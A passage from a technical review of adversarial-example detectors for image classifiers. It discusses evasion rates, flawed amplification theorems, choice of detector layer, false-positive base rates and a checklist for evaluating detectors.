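| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 33.6% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 46.6% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 70.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The evasion rate can be low even when the detector misses a noticeable share of successful attacks. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.1, D_Adv missed 12.6% of the successful attacks, but few attacks succeeded at that budget.

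The certified shares fell sharply under this attack. For D_Adv on VGG16 at ε = 0.1, the share was 9.0%, compared with 76.4% under BIM. Zhang and colleagues raised it to 98.0% by probing each input several times and keeping the largest estimate of L. In their main experiments, the repeated probing took about 2.6 times as long on CIFAR-10 and added two percentage points to the false positive rate at that budget.

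However, the attack is not well suited to evading the detectors. D_Adv flags an input when its ten-step search changes the prediction, so an attacker needs a misclassified point from which that search fails. A large margin helps, but a point where the gradients are nearly zero or lead in the wrong direction might work better. An attacker who knows the algorithm could simulate the defender's search and optimize against it. The low evasion rates are encouraging, but they do not measure how the detectors would perform against such an attack.

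Zhang and colleagues did not run the detector-aware attack on SortNet. The margin test with the global constant doesn't need to be tested against this attack, because its guarantee covers every attack within the budget. That guarantee doesn't apply to D_Adv and D_lc on the same network.

### Looking for growth between layers

Another group of detectors looks for small perturbations that grow as they pass through the network. The spectral norm seems relevant because it sets an upper limit on this growth, but it does not guarantee that a perturbation will grow.

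*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) infers from the usual layer bound that a layer amplifies a perturbation when σ(W) is above 1 and shrinks it when σ(W) is below 1. The bound supports only the claim about shrinking. For example, the layer diag(3, 0.5) has σ(W) = 3 but halves any change along the second coordinate. The paper's method, which adjusts the training of each layer separately, instead measures how far perturbations move the layer's activations relative to their size.

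A matrix lengthens every change to its input exactly when it has at least as many outputs as inputs and its smallest singular value is above 1. A whole classifier cannot do this. A CIFAR-10 network, for example, turns 3,072 pixel values into ten scores, so at any input where its Jacobian exists, tiny changes in many directions have no effect on the scores to first order. A theorem that guarantees growth can therefore apply only to certain changes, such as those an attacker would choose.

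Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, use growth to detect attacks without measuring any weights. They train a small regression network on the classifier's internal features:

1. Pass an image through the classifier and record features from early layers and from a late layer.
2. Train the regression network to predict the late features from the early ones.
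3. For a new input, compare the prediction with the actual late features, and flag the input if the error is large.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it as a dog. If the early features have hardly changed, the regression network still predicts late features typical of a cat. The actual late features have moved towards those of a dog, so the prediction error is large.

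An earlier version of the work, *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2024), gives a theorem to support this. If a_k(x) is the output of layer k, the theorem states that an adversarial change moves the final output more than the first layer's output:

‖a_n(x̂) − a_n(x)‖_∞ > ‖a_1(x̂) − a_1(x)‖_∞

The proof starts from the fact that attacks are designed to change the final output as much as possible with a small change to the input. The next step is the claim that a perturbation aligned with the weights grows as it moves through the layers, with a citation to the paper that introduced FGSM. This claim is what had to be proved, and the proof does not derive it.

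The inequality also fails for some networks. Rescaling a ReLU network's first two layers can make the change after the first layer 1,000 times as large without altering any prediction, but no class probability can change by more than 1. In an experiment on ResNet-50, Mumcu and Yilmaz reduce this problem by dividing the change in a layer's activations by the combined size of its clean and adversarial activations, so the measure doesn't depend on the layer's scale.

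The detector is based on a corollary about a function f that predicts the final output from the first layer's output. According to the corollary, if f is stable, meaning that small changes to the image hardly affect its prediction, its error must be larger for an adversarial sample than for the clean image. Stability is essential because the classifier's own remaining layers also map the first layer's output to the final output, without error even for adversarial samples, so a regression network that copied them perfectly could not detect those samples.

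The detector therefore needs a regression network that is accurate on clean images but much less sensitive than the classifier. Mumcu and Yilmaz train this network with ordinary mean squared error, so any stability comes from the training data and the network's limited size. A natural experiment would be to limit the spectral norms of its layers as well, which could help because the product of those norms bounds the network's sensitivity.

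The detector's empirical results are much stronger than the theory behind it. Across 672 combinations of attack, dataset, model and defence in image recognition, its average performance was 97.6%, compared with 82.9% for the next best method. It also worked on video and speech, and was orders of magnitude faster than existing defences. Users can't infer from this average how many clean inputs the detector would flag at the threshold they choose. An attacker who knows the regression network could try to keep its error small while changing the prediction, so the detector needs testing against that strategy.

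### The amplification theorem of 2026

In *Detecting Adversarial Data via Provable Adversarial Noise Amplification* (2026), Mumcu and Yilmaz returned to the missing proof. They write that earlier detectors had relied on the growth of adversarial noise "without a formal mathematical justification", a description that also fits their own earlier theorem.

The new theorem gives sufficient conditions for a classifier to amplify adversarial noise. A classifier that does not meet these conditions might still amplify the noise, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

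Mumcu and Yilmaz also propose training the network with a custom spectral loss and a particular architecture to strengthen the amplification and make it easier to detect. The detector itself operates entirely at inference time. They report that it was effective against state-of-the-art attacks and an adaptive attack designed to defeat it.

Applying the full method to a finished classifier requires retraining it. It is therefore better to compare the method with both adversarial training, which also requires retraining, and detectors that work with any existing model.

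The approach also conflicts with the margin test. A small Lipschitz constant lowers the margin threshold, so fewer clean images fall below it, whereas a growth detector works better when adversarial changes become large in later layers. If training strengthens this growth, the classifier may become easier to fool whenever the detector misses an attack. Judging whether the trade is worthwhile would require measuring the classifier's robust accuracy with the detector off and the evasion rate with it on.

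### Where to attach a detector

Sensitivity measurements can also help a designer choose which layer a detector should use. The 2021 study of adversarial noise sensitivity, which chose layer 7 of its 19-layer network, measured changes in activations, not weights. Measuring activations can lead to a different choice of layer than ranking layers by spectral norm.

Suppose one layer has a norm of 10, but the attack's changes mostly miss the directions the layer stretches, so the relative change in activations only rises from 2% to 3%. The next layer has a norm of 2 and raises the relative change from 3% to 6%. The first layer ranks higher by norm, but the relative change available to a detector is larger after the second. Another advantage of using relative changes is that rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't affect them, although it changes the norm.

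In other networks, the effects of adversarial perturbations have appeared at different depths. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) shows a handwritten 3 whose feature map is visibly noisier after an early block of ResNet-18 when PGD has altered the image. This is a single example, used to motivate a set of detectors that take the network's internal features as input. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) cites earlier work in which perturbations often left the early features largely intact and caused sharp changes deeper in the network, and it bases its detector on inconsistencies between layers. In BERT, Sapenov and Sapenov found their signal only at the end of the network.

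A layer number chosen for one network is therefore a poor guide for another. Designers should measure the change at each layer of their own network under several attacks, then test the chosen layer on images and attacks not used to choose it. An early layer lets the system reject an input before computing the rest of the network, but this is useful only if the signal is already clear there.

### How many flagged inputs are adversarial

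When adversarial images are rare, most of the images a detector flags can be clean, even if it catches every attack. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are adversarial. D_Adv on VGG16 had a false positive rate of 29.5% at ε = 0.1. At that rate, it would flag about 2,920 of the 9,900 clean images. Even if it also caught all 100 adversarial ones, only about 3% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

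The general formula, with p as the share of inputs that are adversarial, is

share of flags that are correct = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies it to the same 10,000 images, assuming that the detector catches every attack.

| False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
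| 29.5% | 2,920 | 3.3% |
| 3.6% | 356 | 22% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91% |

D_lc achieved the 3.6% rate on the vision transformer at ε = 0.1. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, only 0.3% of the inputs flagged by a detector with the 29.5% rate would be adversarial.

Whether a 29.5% false positive rate is acceptable depends on what happens after the detector rejects an input. Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, a second identity check for access control, and a safe stop for a self-driving car. Asking some people for a second check may be tolerable, but a car whose camera takes 30 pictures a second would get about nine false alarms every second and could not stop for each one. Some newer work, including *VoteAlign* (2026), explicitly aims for a low false positive rate.

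### What to check before trusting a detector

The following checks apply to detectors of any kind, whether or not they use a norm.

1. **Threshold.** Choose it on a separate set of images, then report true and false positive rates at that same threshold. A true positive rate means nothing alone, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%.
2. **Attacks counted.** State the norm and the budget, and count only adversarial samples that stay within the budget and change the prediction. Including failed attacks changes the result without showing whether the detector stops harmful ones.
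3. **Clean inputs.** Use images like those the system will receive, including ones that it misclassifies. Blurred or noisy photographs should be among them, because a detector may flag anything unusual.
4. **Detector-aware attack.** Aim the attack at the rule that the detector actually applies, including any search it runs. Report the evasion rate together with the attack's success rate without the detector.
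5. **Simple baseline.** Compare the detector with a plain margin threshold at the same false positive rate. If a score only multiplies or divides every margin by the same weight norm, it will rank inputs exactly as the margin does.
6. **Guarantee.** State where L comes from and whether it is valid for every permitted input.
7. **Whole system.** Report how many clean and attacked inputs the system answers correctly, answers wrongly and refuses, and compare this with an adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr showed in 2022 that robust detection and robust classification are closely related in theory, so a detector that seems far better than the best robust classifiers needs especially careful testing.
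8. **Running conditions.** Give the time per input and the share of flags that would be correct at a realistic rate of attack. D_Adv took 0.07 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.19 seconds for an ImageNet image on a data-centre graphics processor, and D_lc took about twice as long.
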